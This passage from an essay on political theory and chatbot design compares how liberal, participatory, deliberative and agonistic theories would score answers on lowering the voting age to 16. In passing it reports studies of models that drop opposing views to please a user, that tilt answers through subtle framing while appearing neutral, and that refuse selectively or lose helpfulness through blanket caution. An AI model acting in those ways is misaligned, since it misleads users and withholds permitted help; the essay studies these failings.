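| Diversity of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The models discussed the topics about as well as people did, but their gain in meta-consensus was less than a third of the human gain, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The gain was largest, at about 0.24, on a practical question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. The models' DRI fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The results for particular subjects are only suggestive because there were just 12 topics.

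Some of the low diversity is to be expected, because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner had turned off the randomness in their output. But groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5, half the human figure, so using copies of one model doesn't fully explain the similarity.

In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on the views of real participants. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI didn't improve. The agents moved closer together on considerations but not on preferences, whereas people in the assemblies had moved further on preferences. Flechtner concludes that models adjust their reasons to fit their preferences. That conclusion seems too strong, because each agent was instructed to adopt its viewpoint consistently and would have had to disobey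 to change its mind.

### What group tests can show about a single answer

The DRI can't score a single answer because it compares pairs of people, but it could score the answer's readers. A researcher could survey a group of people, have half of them read an answer that lists positions and the other half read one that also gives reasons and objections, and then survey everyone again. If the objections help people deliberate, the DRI should rise more among those who read the second answer.

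Flechtner's experiment also tests whether models can reason together and revise their own views, which a deliberative answer doesn't require. On Manin's account, the reader does the reasoning and revising, and the model only has to supply good arguments. Flechtner accepts this use, and lists summarising information and raising considerations a person may have missed among the legitimate roles for AI. But Flechtner objects to treating a model's conclusion as the result of deliberation. If a chatbot sets out four cases and then says that "on balance" 16 is the right age, it has given the reader one more opinion, and the reader has no reason to give it extra weight.

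The similarity between the models does matter for single answers. It is clearest in the transcripts, where Flechtner found that the agents acknowledged each other's points and built elaborate policies together but rarely defended incompatible positions. A model writing a single answer could easily do the same, stating each view in a form that the other sides would accept. An auditor can check for this by asking whether the case for keeping the voting age at 18 contains anything that supporters of votes at 16 would dispute. If it doesn't, the answer has probably left out the real disagreement. General approval isn't a good sign either, a point Flechtner makes about the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to endorse.

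The DRI doesn't account for power, as Flechtner acknowledges. Researchers draw the survey's statements from public debate, so an argument that never entered that debate won't be among them. A group could reach perfect meta-consensus on the statements in front of it and never notice that one was missing.

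## The agonistic case: the answer should keep conflict open and show who is left out

Agonistic theorists expect every debate, even a carefully run one, to leave out some arguments or people. They care most about whether the losers can see what happened and challenge it, whereas a deliberative theorist who finds an overlooked argument will want to add it to the debate.

### Conflict without a final answer

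In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) argues against Habermas and the philosopher John Rawls, who both hoped that free and equal citizens could reach a reasoned agreement on the basic terms of their politics.

Mouffe's first premise is that some political conflicts have no rational solution. Liberal democracy combines individual rights with rule by the people, and no arrangement fully satisfies both. Even people who believe in liberty and equality disagree about what these ideals require. For example, people who want a voting age of 16 and people who want 18 can all believe in political equality but disagree about who counts as an equal. Each side can give reasons, but Mouffe quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", and she compares changing sides to a conversion. Habermas accepts that real discussions fall short of his ideal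 but blames practical obstacles, such as people's attachment to their own interests. Mouffe thinks the ideal is impossible even in principle, since people can reason together only because they already share a way of life, and no way of life is neutral.

Her second premise is that every settlement excludes someone, because ending a debate means choosing one possibility over others. The right to vote is an unusually clear case, because a decision on the voting age requires an earlier decision about who gets to take part. Adults elect the House of Commons that votes on the bill, so 16-year-olds have no vote on whether to include them. If the bill passes, 15-year-olds will still be excluded in the same way.

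The third premise is that presenting a settlement as neutral hides the exclusion. Mouffe accepts that democracies need limits, but wants people to admit that these are political choices, not requirements of reason or morality. People who oppose a voting age of 18 are simply confused if reason requires it, but if a majority chose it, they can try to build a different majority.

She concludes that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries can compromise, but she regards compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". She also warns that when politics offers no real choice, people either lose interest or put their passions into religious and ethnic identities, which democratic politics handles badly. She mentions the rise of the extreme right in Europe, but doesn't show that too much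 consensus caused it.

Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, identifies a gap in this argument. Even if power shapes every consensus, some of the resulting exclusions may be justified. Four-year-olds can't vote and women once couldn't, but Mouffe's premises alone give no basis for deciding which exclusion to fight. Fossen thinks most agonists also rely on a commitment to emancipation, meaning they want to expose and repair the harm exclusions cause. He also separates the claim that reason is nothing but power from the weaker claim that reasoning is never completely free of power, though Mouffe tends to run the two together. The weaker claim is enough to justify keeping questions open. A chatbot developer should prefer it, because treating every argument as a power play would leave little reason to report any of them accurately.

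### Honig, Connolly and the critical theorists

Agonists want different things from conflict. According to Tambakaki's *Agonism Reloaded* (2016), Mouffe wants the left to work through state institutions to replace the dominance of free-market ideas, while the American theorist Bonnie Honig looks to ordinary people's everyday struggles. In *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics*, Honig criticises philosophers from Kant to Rawls for using principles of law and reason to protect their theories from political conflict. She values disruption as an occasion for people to exercise freedom.

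In an interview with Nick Pearce, Honig describes the state as one player in politics, not a referee above the fray. An AI company that followed her wouldn't present its model as a referee either. She also thinks democracy needs "public things" to fight over, such as schools, parks and broadcasters. When presidential candidate Mitt Romney promised to cut funding for the US public broadcaster PBS, people rallied round Big Bird, a character from one of its children's programmes. Commentators laughed, but Honig saw a real attachment to a public institution. An answer in her spirit about the voting age would direct readers to the bill itself, which they can fight over, as well as to principles.

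William Connolly, another American theorist, puts more weight on how opponents treat each other. *Agonized liberalism*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, describes his ideal as "agonistic respect", which includes forbearance between people with different identities. Paxton, who studies how institutions could put agonism into practice, contrasts this hope for better relations with Mouffe's hope that conflict will motivate people to take part. Connolly's hope suggests testing whether an answer leads readers to respect their opponents more, while Mouffe's suggests testing whether it leads them to care more about the outcome.

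Mouffe thinks Honig and Connolly are too optimistic because they leave open the possibility that ethics will one day completely absorb politics. Cassegard (2016) quotes her similar complaint that Hannah Arendt, whose work influenced Honig, offers an "agonism without antagonism". But *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice* objects that Mouffe's own theory lets the struggle between friends and enemies override democratic norms, which is dangerous when white nationalism is growing. Connolly's theory is the safer guide to tone for a chatbot that talks to people from every camp.

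The critical theorists Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser share the agonists' suspicion of debates that claim to be open to all. Young argued that a preference for calm, general argument favours educated people, and wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count as political communication too. Fraser described how excluded groups form their own publics, where they find words for their experience. Feminists, for example, put the term "sexual harassment" into circulation. Both want marginalised groups to take part as equals and see their exclusion as an injustice that society can reduce. Mouffe, by contrast, claims that even a debate in which everybody is heard will end in a decision that excludes someone.

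In an answer about the voting age, a critical theorist might start with 16-year-olds who have jobs or care for a parent. An agonist would want their accounts too, but would present the case for 18 just as forcefully, because agonists see its defenders as legitimate opponents, not just obstacles to justice.

It isn't clear that agonism helps minorities. Deveaux (1999), in *Agonism and pluralism*, found that agonism's defenders had done little to show that more conflict leads to more respect for cultural and religious differences. She also points out that some communities don't see politics as central to a good life and would rather stay out of it. Gorup goes further, arguing that Connolly's theory doesn't account for structural privilege. A developer whose main aim is to get marginalised people heard would do better to follow Young and Fraser.

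### Provocative is not the same as agonistic

The metrics of Vrijenhoek and colleagues give a critical recommender higher scores for emotional content and for mentioning minorities. In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Sax welcomes both ideas but argues that they aren't enough to make a recommender agonistic. Agonism aims to turn enemies into adversaries, and a constant supply of angry articles about immigration or vaccines could do the opposite. Including minority voices doesn't guarantee agonism either, because minority speakers can also treat opponents as enemies.

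Sax uses the Covid pandemic to show which views an agonist would include in the debate. An agonist would make room for people who wanted to eliminate the virus, people who wanted to reopen the economy and accept more deaths, and people who doubted the vaccines. Their contributions could be passionate and hostile to the establishment. But an agonist would exclude the claim that those in power are criminals who want to harm the population, because it denies them any legitimate place in the debate.

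The voting age shows how hard this line is to draw. "Keep the voting age at 18" denies 16-year-olds a vote, though not the right to argue for one. A defender of 18 would call this a reasonable rule about elections. A 16-year-old campaigner might say that it treats her as someone who doesn't count, which is how people treat enemies. Somebody has to decide which of them is right, and Sax admits that this raises the question of who interprets the rules. Mouffe keeps the category of enemy too, and in her later essay *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, in the magazine Electra, she applies it to people who reject the basis of pluralist democracy.

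Sax also tentatively suggests that a recommender could learn how much provocation each reader can take before starting to see opponents as enemies, but says software could not do this reliably when he wrote. A chatbot might do better, because its users reveal more about themselves. But the company running it would have to collect detailed data on each user's political temperament, and Sax argues that such data gives companies power over their users.

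This power is his other main concern. He cites interviews at a dozen European news organisations in which editors, technologists and managers saw the purpose of recommenders differently. Outsiders can rarely tell whose view prevailed, and people can't contest a decision if they don't know what it was or whom to complain to. Once people are used to a tool, they also stop noticing it and attend only to the information it gives them, so they no longer think to question it. This probably happens more easily with a fluent chatbot than with a list of headlines.

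On this view, even a perfectly worded answer would fail if the company behind it were unaccountable. The company would also have to publish its instructions for contested questions, say who is responsible for them, and give people who feel misrepresented a way to challenge them.

### Writing the answer

An agonistic answer on the voting age could open like this: "This question assumes that 18 is normal and that changing it needs justification. Adults set that limit, and the people it excludes can't vote on it." Supporters of 18 could fairly complain that this favours their opponents, so the answer should also say what the reformers take for granted, such as that 16 is a natural place to stop.

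Three of the four positions in the poll accept that there should be an age limit and disagree only about where or when it should apply. An agonist would include the fourth, abolishing the limit, even if hardly anyone supports it, because it exposes the assumption the others share. Two or three good sentences would be enough, rather than the 62.5% of the space it would get in strict inverse proportion to its support.

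The answer should name the opposing camps and what each stands to win or lose. A deliberative answer can present an argument without identifying who makes it. An agonist would want the answer to explain that parties expecting teenagers' support would gain from a lower voting age, that parties not expecting it would lose, and that older voters would become a slightly smaller share of the electorate. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they help explain the conflict.

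The answer should also keep some of the passion. If campaigners on either side are angry, it should quote them and say who they are rather than paraphrase them in neutral prose. The model mustn't invent a teenager to speak for the young, because an invented person has no stake in the outcome and can't object to how the model uses them. It also shouldn't let one real teenager represent all the others, since half of the 16- and 17-year-olds in the survey reported by ITV News opposed the change.

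Many balanced answers end with the claim that both sides want a healthy democracy. An agonistic answer would leave this out and end with what is still in dispute, such as the proposed amendments to the bill. It could describe "16 for local elections only" as a truce in which each side gave something up, but not as the sensible middle.

Finally, the answer should include a sentence or two on where its list of positions came from and what it left out. Mouffe insists that people who close a debate should take responsibility for doing so rather than hide behind general rules. "Our model follows neutrality guidelines" is an example of what she objects to. But a model's account of why it framed an answer as it did may be wrong, so it is better to disclose things that outsiders can check, such as the poll it used and the developer's written instructions.

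### A codebook for enemies and adversaries

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, offer a possible test of the line between agonism and antagonism. Their codebook, a set of rules for labelling texts, divides tweets into three groups:

- Antagonization portrays a person or group as an enemy or threat, or makes contemptuous personal attacks that deny them legitimacy.
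- Criticism objects to actions, decisions or ideas without doing either.
- Everything else is "none".

The two researchers each labelled the same 1,000 German tweets and disagreed on about a quarter of them. Their kappa was 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the hard cases involved sarcasm or words such as "panicmongering", which fall between criticism and ridicule. After settling their differences, they tested 34 open language models against the agreed labels. The best model found 77% of the antagonizing tweets but only 44% of the critical ones.

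They then applied it to more than 17 million tweets from trending topics between 2021 and 2023, and used their own labels to correct for its errors. About 33% of the tweets were antagonizing and 21% were critical. Antagonizing tweets made up 49% of the right-leaning camp's tweets and 28% of the left-leaning camp's. Pournaki and Olbrich note that right-leaning parties were in opposition for most of this period, which may explain part of the gap.

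One result offers agonists some support. The most active retweeters on the right shared the other camp's criticism 1.51 times as often as its tweets that expressed no opposition, and those on the left did so 1.26 times as often. For antagonization, the factors were only 1.07 and 0.82. Criticism may therefore reach opponents more often than hostility does. But these accounts rarely retweeted the other camp, so the figures rest on few cases.

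Pournaki and Olbrich don't claim to measure Mouffe's concepts directly. For her, antagonism is a permanent possibility in human relations, and it can exist without hostile words. Agonistic debate can also be much more heated than their "criticism" category allows. A few invented sentences about the voting age show the mismatch:

| Sentence in an answer | Likely label | Does it deny opponents a place in politics? |
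|---|---|---|
| "Refusing 16-year-olds the vote is unjust, and Parliament should stop doing it." | Criticism | No |
| "People who defend 18 are cowards." | Antagonization | No |
| "Supporters of votes at 16 are enemies of the nation and don't belong in politics." | Antagonization | Yes |
| "One campaigner says that supporters of 18 'don't belong in politics'." | None | Yes, in the quoted words |

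The last row matters most for chatbots. The codebook labels only the author's stance, so hostility that the author merely reports counts as "none". This makes sense for tweets, but an AI answer consists largely of other people's views. A model could fill an answer with quotations that call one side enemies and still pass. The software also may not apply the rule reliably. It listed the right-wing party AfD among the main targets of the right-leaning camp, partly because of tweets that complained about attacks on the party. An auditor should therefore label quoted voices separately and check whether the hostile ones target only one side.

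The classifier would also need to be tested again on AI answers, because its errors depended on who was writing. Among accounts in neither camp, it overestimated antagonization by about eight percentage points. It also classifies each tweet separately. Pournaki and Olbrich warn that people can portray someone as an enemy over many messages without doing so explicitly in any of them, and this could also happen in a long chat.

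Finally, they caution that antagonization isn't always harmful. It may be right to deny legitimacy to someone who is trying to destroy democracy, and movements against injustice may need to draw a sharp line between those responsible and those affected. The codebook doesn't distinguish these cases from ordinary abuse. At best, it can identify an answer that antagonizes. It can't establish that an answer is agonistic, because a bland summary with no conflict would get a perfect score.

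### Does agonism rely on deliberation?

Dahlberg argues with some force that Mouffe reads Habermas too narrowly, though he concedes that Habermas's own dislike of emotional and aesthetic communication encourages her reading. Engelken-Jorge argues that her critique of the deliberative model fails because it rests on a mistaken idea of reason. Andrew Knops and Eva Erman argue that agonism itself relies on deliberation. Adversaries who respect each other's rights already agree on something important, and they presumably have reasons for it.

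Mouffe would reply that people become democrats and learn to accept opponents through institutions and practices that make them identify with democratic values, not through proof that democracy is rational. This is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't show that these practices could work without people giving each other reasons. Her critics seem right that she contrasts agonistic and deliberative democracy too sharply, particularly when deliberative theorists ask only for meta-consensus.

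Deliberative and agonistic answers still differ somewhat, though. An answer can meet deliberative standards by giving the best reasons for every position on a list, but an agonist will still ask who wrote the list and who benefits from it.

### Scoring an answer without settling the question

If every settlement excludes someone, so does a metric for agonistic answers. A developer who scored answers for "naming the opposing camps" would have to settle on a fixed list of camps, and anyone outside those camps would become harder to see. The model would probably also learn to add the same sentence about excluded voices to every answer, and readers would soon skip it. Honig makes a similar complaint about government in her interview with Pearce. She thinks targets and standards often produce only the appearance of accountability and keep everybody busy with forms.

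Mouffe's theory has a reasonable reply to this objection. She accepts settlements but wants people to treat them as provisional and admit who made them. A developer could put an expiry date on the metric, publish the list of camps, and let people left off it argue for a place. The objection therefore defeats a permanent agonistic score but not a temporary check. It also counts against metrics based on the other theories if their owners present them as neutral.

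A harder problem is that the company still decides which challenges to accept. Tambakaki reports that the theorist Antonio Vázquez-Arroyo criticized another agonist, James Tully, on the grounds that agonistic resistance has little effect on entrenched economic power. Agonists would gain little beyond livelier prose if a company published answers full of conflict about votes at 16 but never let anyone contest its control of the model.

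Deveaux raises a different worry, that some groups gain from keeping a conflict unresolved. A party that wanted to delay lowering the voting age to 16 could keep asking for more debate. But a decision can be made now and still stay open to challenge. If Parliament lowered the voting age this year, an agonistic answer would report that the new law is in force and still give the case against it.

### One voice for every camp

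A chatbot may be unable to stage a real conflict. In a debate, opponents can interrupt, accuse each other of lying and refuse to accept the terms of the question. A model writes both sides, so neither can surprise the other, and it has nothing to lose whichever side wins. Even when it quotes real people, it chooses the quotations and decides who gets the last word.

Developers can reduce the problem by having a model write each camp's passage from that camp's own publications, with links, and by inviting the camp to correct it. They could also have several models argue with each other, but Flechtner's citizens' assemblies of AI agents suggest that the models would soon start agreeing, and neither approach gives the user an opponent who can answer back.

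An agonist should probably accept the objection and expect less of the answer. It can describe the conflict accurately, say that it is unresolved, and tell the user where to take part. Sax calls news recommenders only a very partial answer to the problem of diversity in a democracy, and the same is true of chatbots. A 16-year-old who wants to change the voting age needs adversaries who can lose an election, and a chatbot can't provide them.

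## The same answers scored under all four theories

Whichever theory of democracy a developer chooses, some users will prefer another, so it helps to know how an answer written for one theory does by the standards of the rest. Suppose a chatbot could give any of five 400-word answers to the voting-age question, dividing the text among the four positions as follows:

| Answer | Keep 18 | 16 for all elections | 16 for local elections only | Abolish the limit |
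|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Two-sided | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Tailored | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Minority-first | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The two-sided answer takes the form "some people say this, others say that". The tailored answer is for the student with a school debate tomorrow, who asked for the case for lowering the age and a brief summary of what her opponents will say.

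### Measuring the distance to each target

People who study automatic summaries already measure single texts in this way. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) applies the distinction between equal and proportional representation to summaries. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of a summary came from each group and compared that with a target, which could be the proportions of the source, an equal split or any split a user wanted. These targets roughly match the participatory, deliberative and liberal theories, respectively, but the study tested only the proportional one. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) shows that the choice matters. It reports very different fairness results for the same summaries under proportional representation and under a rule that each side should have the same fraction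 of its opinions mentioned.

For the voting age, the targets are:

- The reflective target, for participatory theory, copies the fictitious poll: 50/30/15/5.
- The equal target, for deliberative theory, is 25% each.
- The inverse target, for critical theory, starts from the reciprocal of each share (1/50, 1/30, 1/15 and 1/5). These add up to 0.32, and dividing each by that total gives 6.25/10.4/20.8/62.5.
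- The liberal target is whatever this user asked for. If "mainly" means four-fifths of the text, the student's request comes to 10/80/10/0.

Two of these targets only roughly represent their theories. Most participatory texts favor guaranteeing every significant view some room over following the poll strictly, and an agonist would accept two or three good sentences on abolition. The liberal target is artificial in a different way, because people don't ask for answers in percentages.

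Total variation distance has a plain meaning here. It is the fraction of the text that would have to switch to another position for the answer to hit the target. For the two-sided answer and the equal target, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.50-0.25| + |0.50-0.25| + |0-0.25| + |0-0.25|\right) = 0.50$$

so 200 of the 400 words would have to change. These are all the distances:

| Answer | Reflective (participatory) | Equal (deliberative) | Inverse (critical) | This user's request (liberal) |
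|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Two-sided | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Equal | 0.30 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Tailored | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Minority-first | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

The answers that score zero do so only because they copy their targets exactly. The tailored answer would no longer score zero if someone else asked for something different.

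The two-sided answer ranks second under the participatory and liberal targets, fourth under the deliberative one and last under the critical one. Its second place under the participatory target overstates how well it represents opinion in the poll. Wu and Bodhwani warn that an answer can have a small total variation distance and still leave out a minority view entirely. The two-sided answer is an example, since it is closer to the poll than the equal answer is but omits the positions of one adult in five.

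It may be so common because it looks fair. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores for seven models with an earlier study of how slanted the same models seemed to people on the same 15 political questions. Models that covered more views tended to seem less neutral (correlation −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish much, but an answer that brings up an unfamiliar position could easily seem to promote it.

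The two-sided answer would also score much better with a shorter list of positions. If the developer merged the three reform positions into "change the law", the poll would split 50/50. The reflective, equal and inverse targets would then all be 50/50, and the two-sided answer would match all three. But public opinion would be the same, and readers would still not learn that some reformers want votes at 16 only in local elections.

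### Why no answer can satisfy every theory

Better writing can't remove these conflicts, because the targets themselves are far apart. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The reflective and equal targets are 0.30 apart, so for any answer $A$

$$d(A, \text{reflective}) + d(A, \text{equal}) \ge 0.30$$

The reflective and equal targets are 0.30 apart, so an answer's distances from the two must add up to at least 0.30. A developer can choose how to divide that total but can't reduce it. The inclusive participatory answer, which guarantees each position 60 words and divides the rest by popularity, meets the minimum, at 0.18 from the reflective target and 0.12 from the equal one. The two-sided answer's distances add up to 0.70, which is 0.40 more than the minimum.

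The reflective and equal targets coincide only when the poll is an equal split, and the inverse target then matches them too. The gap between the first two widens as opinion becomes more lopsided, and would reach 0.60 with a poll of 85/5/5/5. The choice between these theories therefore matters most when one view dominates, and can matter very little on the evenly divided questions that make developers most nervous.

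The liberal target conflicts with the others for a different reason. It is at least 0.50 from each of them because of the question this student asked. If she had asked how adults divide on the voting age, the liberal and participatory targets would have been the same.

A developer might look for a compromise that is tolerably close to all four targets. Say that it must be within $t$ of each. To be that close to the reflective target, it needs at least $0.50 - t$ of its text on keeping 18. The student's request requires at least $0.80 - t$ on votes at 16 for all elections, and the inverse target at least $0.833 - t$ on the other two positions together. These shares can't add up to more than 1, so

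$$2.133 - 3t \le 1, \qquad t \ge 0.378$$

An answer split 12/42/15/31 comes within about 0.38 of every target, and no other split has a better worst score. But it gives the most popular position the least room and abolition almost a third of the text, a split that none of the theories would support. Minimising the worst score also assumes that all four theories should count equally, which is contestable.

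The conflict doesn't depend on using total variation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues note that the distance they use in RADio, the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence, also satisfies the triangle inequality. The reflective and equal targets are 0.31 apart on that scale. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which they used earlier, doesn't satisfy the inequality, so this argument wouldn't work with it.

Meeting a target is also harder than setting one. When Zhang and colleagues explained their definition of fairness to GPT-3.5, the proportion of summaries that gave some group less than 80% of its due share fell only from 51% to 47%. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably do better, but a developer would need to check.

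### One passage written four ways

Shares of text measure how much room a view gets, but not how well the answer uses it. Below are four versions of a passage on lowering the voting age to 16 for all elections, one for each theory. Each version has 60 words, so swapping one for another would not change any of the distances.

| Theory | Passage |
|---|---|
| Liberal | "Open with the future: 16-year-olds will live with today's decisions for longer than anyone who can vote now. Then point to Scotland, where most adults opposed votes at 16 before the change and most supported it afterwards. If your opponents call teenagers immature, ask why no adult has to pass a test. I can also write the other side's speech." |
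| Participatory | "About three in ten adults want 16-year-olds to vote in all elections. Many of them say it feels unfair that people can work and pay tax at 16 but not help choose who governs them. A bill to change this is before Parliament. To support or oppose it, write to your MP or contact a campaign group on either side." |
| Deliberative | "The main reason for votes at 16 is that young people will live longest with today's decisions. But 10-year-olds will live with them even longer, so supporters must explain why the limit should be 16. Some argue that 16-year-olds can weigh political arguments about as well as adults. If that turned out to be false, would the case still stand?" |
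| Agonistic | "Adults set the voting age at 18, and those it shuts out can't vote to change it. The Electoral Reform Society is fighting to lower it, while amendments to the bill would keep 18 for House of Commons elections. Parties popular with teenagers stand to gain and their rivals to lose. If reformers win, 15-year-olds will still be shut out." |

The first three answers take their tone from the styles that Vrijenhoek and colleagues assign to each theory. They want a liberal recommender to match the user's own style, a participatory one to sound empathetic, and a deliberative one to sound impartial and rational. They want critical recommenders to write emotionally and allow "shrill tones". The agonistic answer is milder than that, but "fighting" and "shuts out" still make the reformers sound brave and the law sound harsh. To be fair to the reformers' opponents, the case for keeping the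 voting age at 18 would need equally strong language, for example that reformers want to "hand the ballot to children".

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques by which a model can favour a side while appearing objective. Many of them don't change the word count, such as undercutting a point with "but". "Votes at 16 became popular in Scotland, but critics doubt teenagers' judgment" leaves a different impression from the same two claims in the opposite order. The deliberative version uses this construction on purpose, because the theory calls for an objection. It becomes a bias only if the passage on a voting age of 18 has no objection.

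Order matters across the whole answer too, because many people don't read to the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who compared AI responses read only about 55% of each one on average, skipped more words towards the end, and often seemed to make up their minds partway through. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also found that readers paid most attention to the early part of a response. These readers were judging responses, not looking for information, so the 55% figure may not hold for people who are. A reader who stops 55% of the way through the equal answer, with the positions in order of popularity, has read 100 words on keeping 18, 100 on votes at 16 for all elections, 20 on the local compromise and none on abolition. What she has read is 0.41 from the equal target and only 0.09 from the two-sided answer. If she stops at the same point in the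 proportional answer, 91% of what she has read argues for keeping 18.

What people read first can also influence how they judge the rest. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans AI summaries and customer reviews of four products. The summaries had more influence on people who saw them first. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* gave people arguments for and against compulsory voting and genetic engineering. The order affected the attitudes of readers with low verbal ability, but not of those with high verbal ability. An answer that always puts the most popular view first may therefore give that view the biggest advantage among the readers least able to correct for the order.

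A word count also scores 60 words of slogans the same as 60 words of argument. A deliberative theorist would mark down the participatory passage, which gives one reason and no objection, and the agonistic one, which reports what each side wants without properly assessing whether either is right. The liberal passage has three good debating points, but it hides the 10-year-old problem that the student's opponents are likely to raise. She asked for the strongest case, so even a liberal should want a warning about it.

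The four versions also differ in who speaks. In the liberal version, the student will speak. The participatory version reports what ordinary adults feel, the deliberative version attributes its arguments only to "supporters" and "some", and the agonistic version names an organisation. Phan and colleagues count vague attributions such as "critics say" as a form of bias, because nobody is accountable for the opinion. None of the four versions quotes a 16-year-old, so all would disappoint a critical theorist who cares most about marginalised people speaking for themselves.

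The theories' differences probably show most clearly in each answer's last sentence. The liberal version offers another service, the participatory version gives the reader something to do, and the deliberative version asks her to test an argument. The agonistic version ends by mentioning the people who would still have no vote. If an auditor read a few hundred last sentences and found that nearly all of them offered to rewrite the answer or argue another side, the chatbot would be following a liberal theory, whatever its developer said.

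Some of this is possible to check with software. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) has AI judges look for four kinds of bias in an answer:

- ignoring trade-offs and treating one position as the only defensible one
- loaded contrasts, or hedging one side more than the other
- leaving out one side's facts or arguments
- saying what people ought to do when the evidence doesn't settle it

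Measuring each position's share of the text can reveal some omissions, such as a missing position, but it largely misses the other three items on the list. The list also isn't neutral between the theories, because a debate speech written at the student's request would probably fail every item, and a liberal would see nothing wrong with the speech.

### A refusal and a second question

Suppose the chatbot says only that it doesn't discuss political issues. The answer gives no space to any position, so there are no shares to compare with a target, but it is still objectionable under all four theories. A liberal would object that the student made a lawful request and got nothing. A participatory theorist would object that she still doesn't know about the bill, and a deliberative theorist that she has no new reason to consider. An agonist would object that silence helps whoever benefits from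 the current law, but would consider the refusal slightly better if the chatbot said that the company had chosen this policy and told the student where to complain.

Refusing everyone alike is at least more even-handed than refusing selectively. In one example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam but wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked in the same way. They ask models to argue for and against each topic in 50 pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, then score how helpful the responses are and whether the rhetoric is equally favourable across a pair. A model that was equally cautious about everything would do well on rhetoric and badly on helpfulness. Something like this happened when they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. Its score for consistent rhetoric rose from 39% to 51%, while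 its helpfulness score fell from 64% to 52%. A deliberative theorist might accept that trade-off, but a liberal would not.

If the student reads her tailored answer and then asks for the best case for 18, the whole conversation looks much like the two-sided answer. Participatory and deliberative theorists would rate it above the tailored answer alone, and it still follows the student's wishes. But abolition is still missing unless the chatbot mentions it in a sentence at the end of either answer.

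Now suppose that instead of asking a second question, she says she supports votes at 16. A liberal would change nothing, because an opinion isn't a request. A participatory theorist would also change nothing, because society hasn't changed. A deliberative theorist would add objections to her view, and an agonist would keep the defenders of 18 in the answer as worthy opponents. None of them would drop opposing views to suit her, which the models tested by Mundada and colleagues tended to do. A developer could therefore work on this kind of sycophancy before choosing a theory.

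### Would a longer answer or a menu help?

Making the answer longer doesn't change the distances, because a 4,000-word answer split equally is as far from the poll as a 400-word one. But length can help satisfy a version of deliberative theory that requires enough room for each view, whether or not the room is equal. If abolition needs 100 words for a reason and an objection, a proportional answer can provide them at 2,000 words, 1,000 of which would go to "Keep 18".

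Models may already lean this way. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, training and prompts that make a model more helpful move it towards longer responses, which combine information that the original model would have spread over several. But people skip more as they read on. Readers can easily miss the last 100 words of a 2,000-word answer, so the dispute shifts from how much room abolition deserves to where it should go.

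An answer can do more than vary the space it gives each position, though. It could give the poll result in one sentence, set out the four positions at equal length, say who drew up the list, and offer to argue for any of them. This would partly satisfy all four theories and be far more sensible than the 12/42/15/31 compromise. It would still have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and co-workers on social media discussions, in which showing people what percentage of commenters agreed made them conform more to the majority. A deliberative theorist might therefore want the poll to come after the arguments. A participatory theorist would be less worried, because citizens need to know where society stands, among other things.

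The chatbot could instead ask the student what she wants before it answers. It could offer the case for one side, an overview weighted by popularity, an equal hearing for every position, or the views people usually overlook. Each theory gets an option, but letting the user decide is the liberal solution. Participatory and deliberative theorists think people sometimes need information they wouldn't choose, and an agonist would ask who decided which options to offer.

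Answering clarifying questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who did so spent less time reviewing the chatbot's response than those who didn't, even when it contained an error. The responses in that experiment had to meet stated constraints, so the finding may not extend to political questions. If it does, someone who has picked "an equal hearing" from a menu may be less likely to notice that a position is missing.

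Many people who only want a quick answer would find a menu annoying. A more practical design gives a short answer first and puts the choices underneath. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries at the top of a results page shifted people's attitudes on debated issues more than summaries in the middle, although they had no greater effect on support for policies. The short answer would also be at the top, and its developer would still have to decide how much of it to give each of the four positions.

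## Which views count, and where facts end the disagreement

The scores in the voting-age example depend on the pollster's list of four positions. The list doesn't include raising the voting age to 21, so leaving that view out doesn't hurt an answer's score. Someone has to decide which views count before calculating a distance or a coverage score, and the four theories of democracy use different tests to decide this.

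### Four entry tests

Liberals admit any view that is lawful to express. This rule works well when a user has asked for a particular view, but it admits far more views than a short answer can hold. It also lets a government exclude an opinion by banning it.

Participatory theorists admit views that a significant part of society holds. To apply this test, a developer needs a cut-off and a population.

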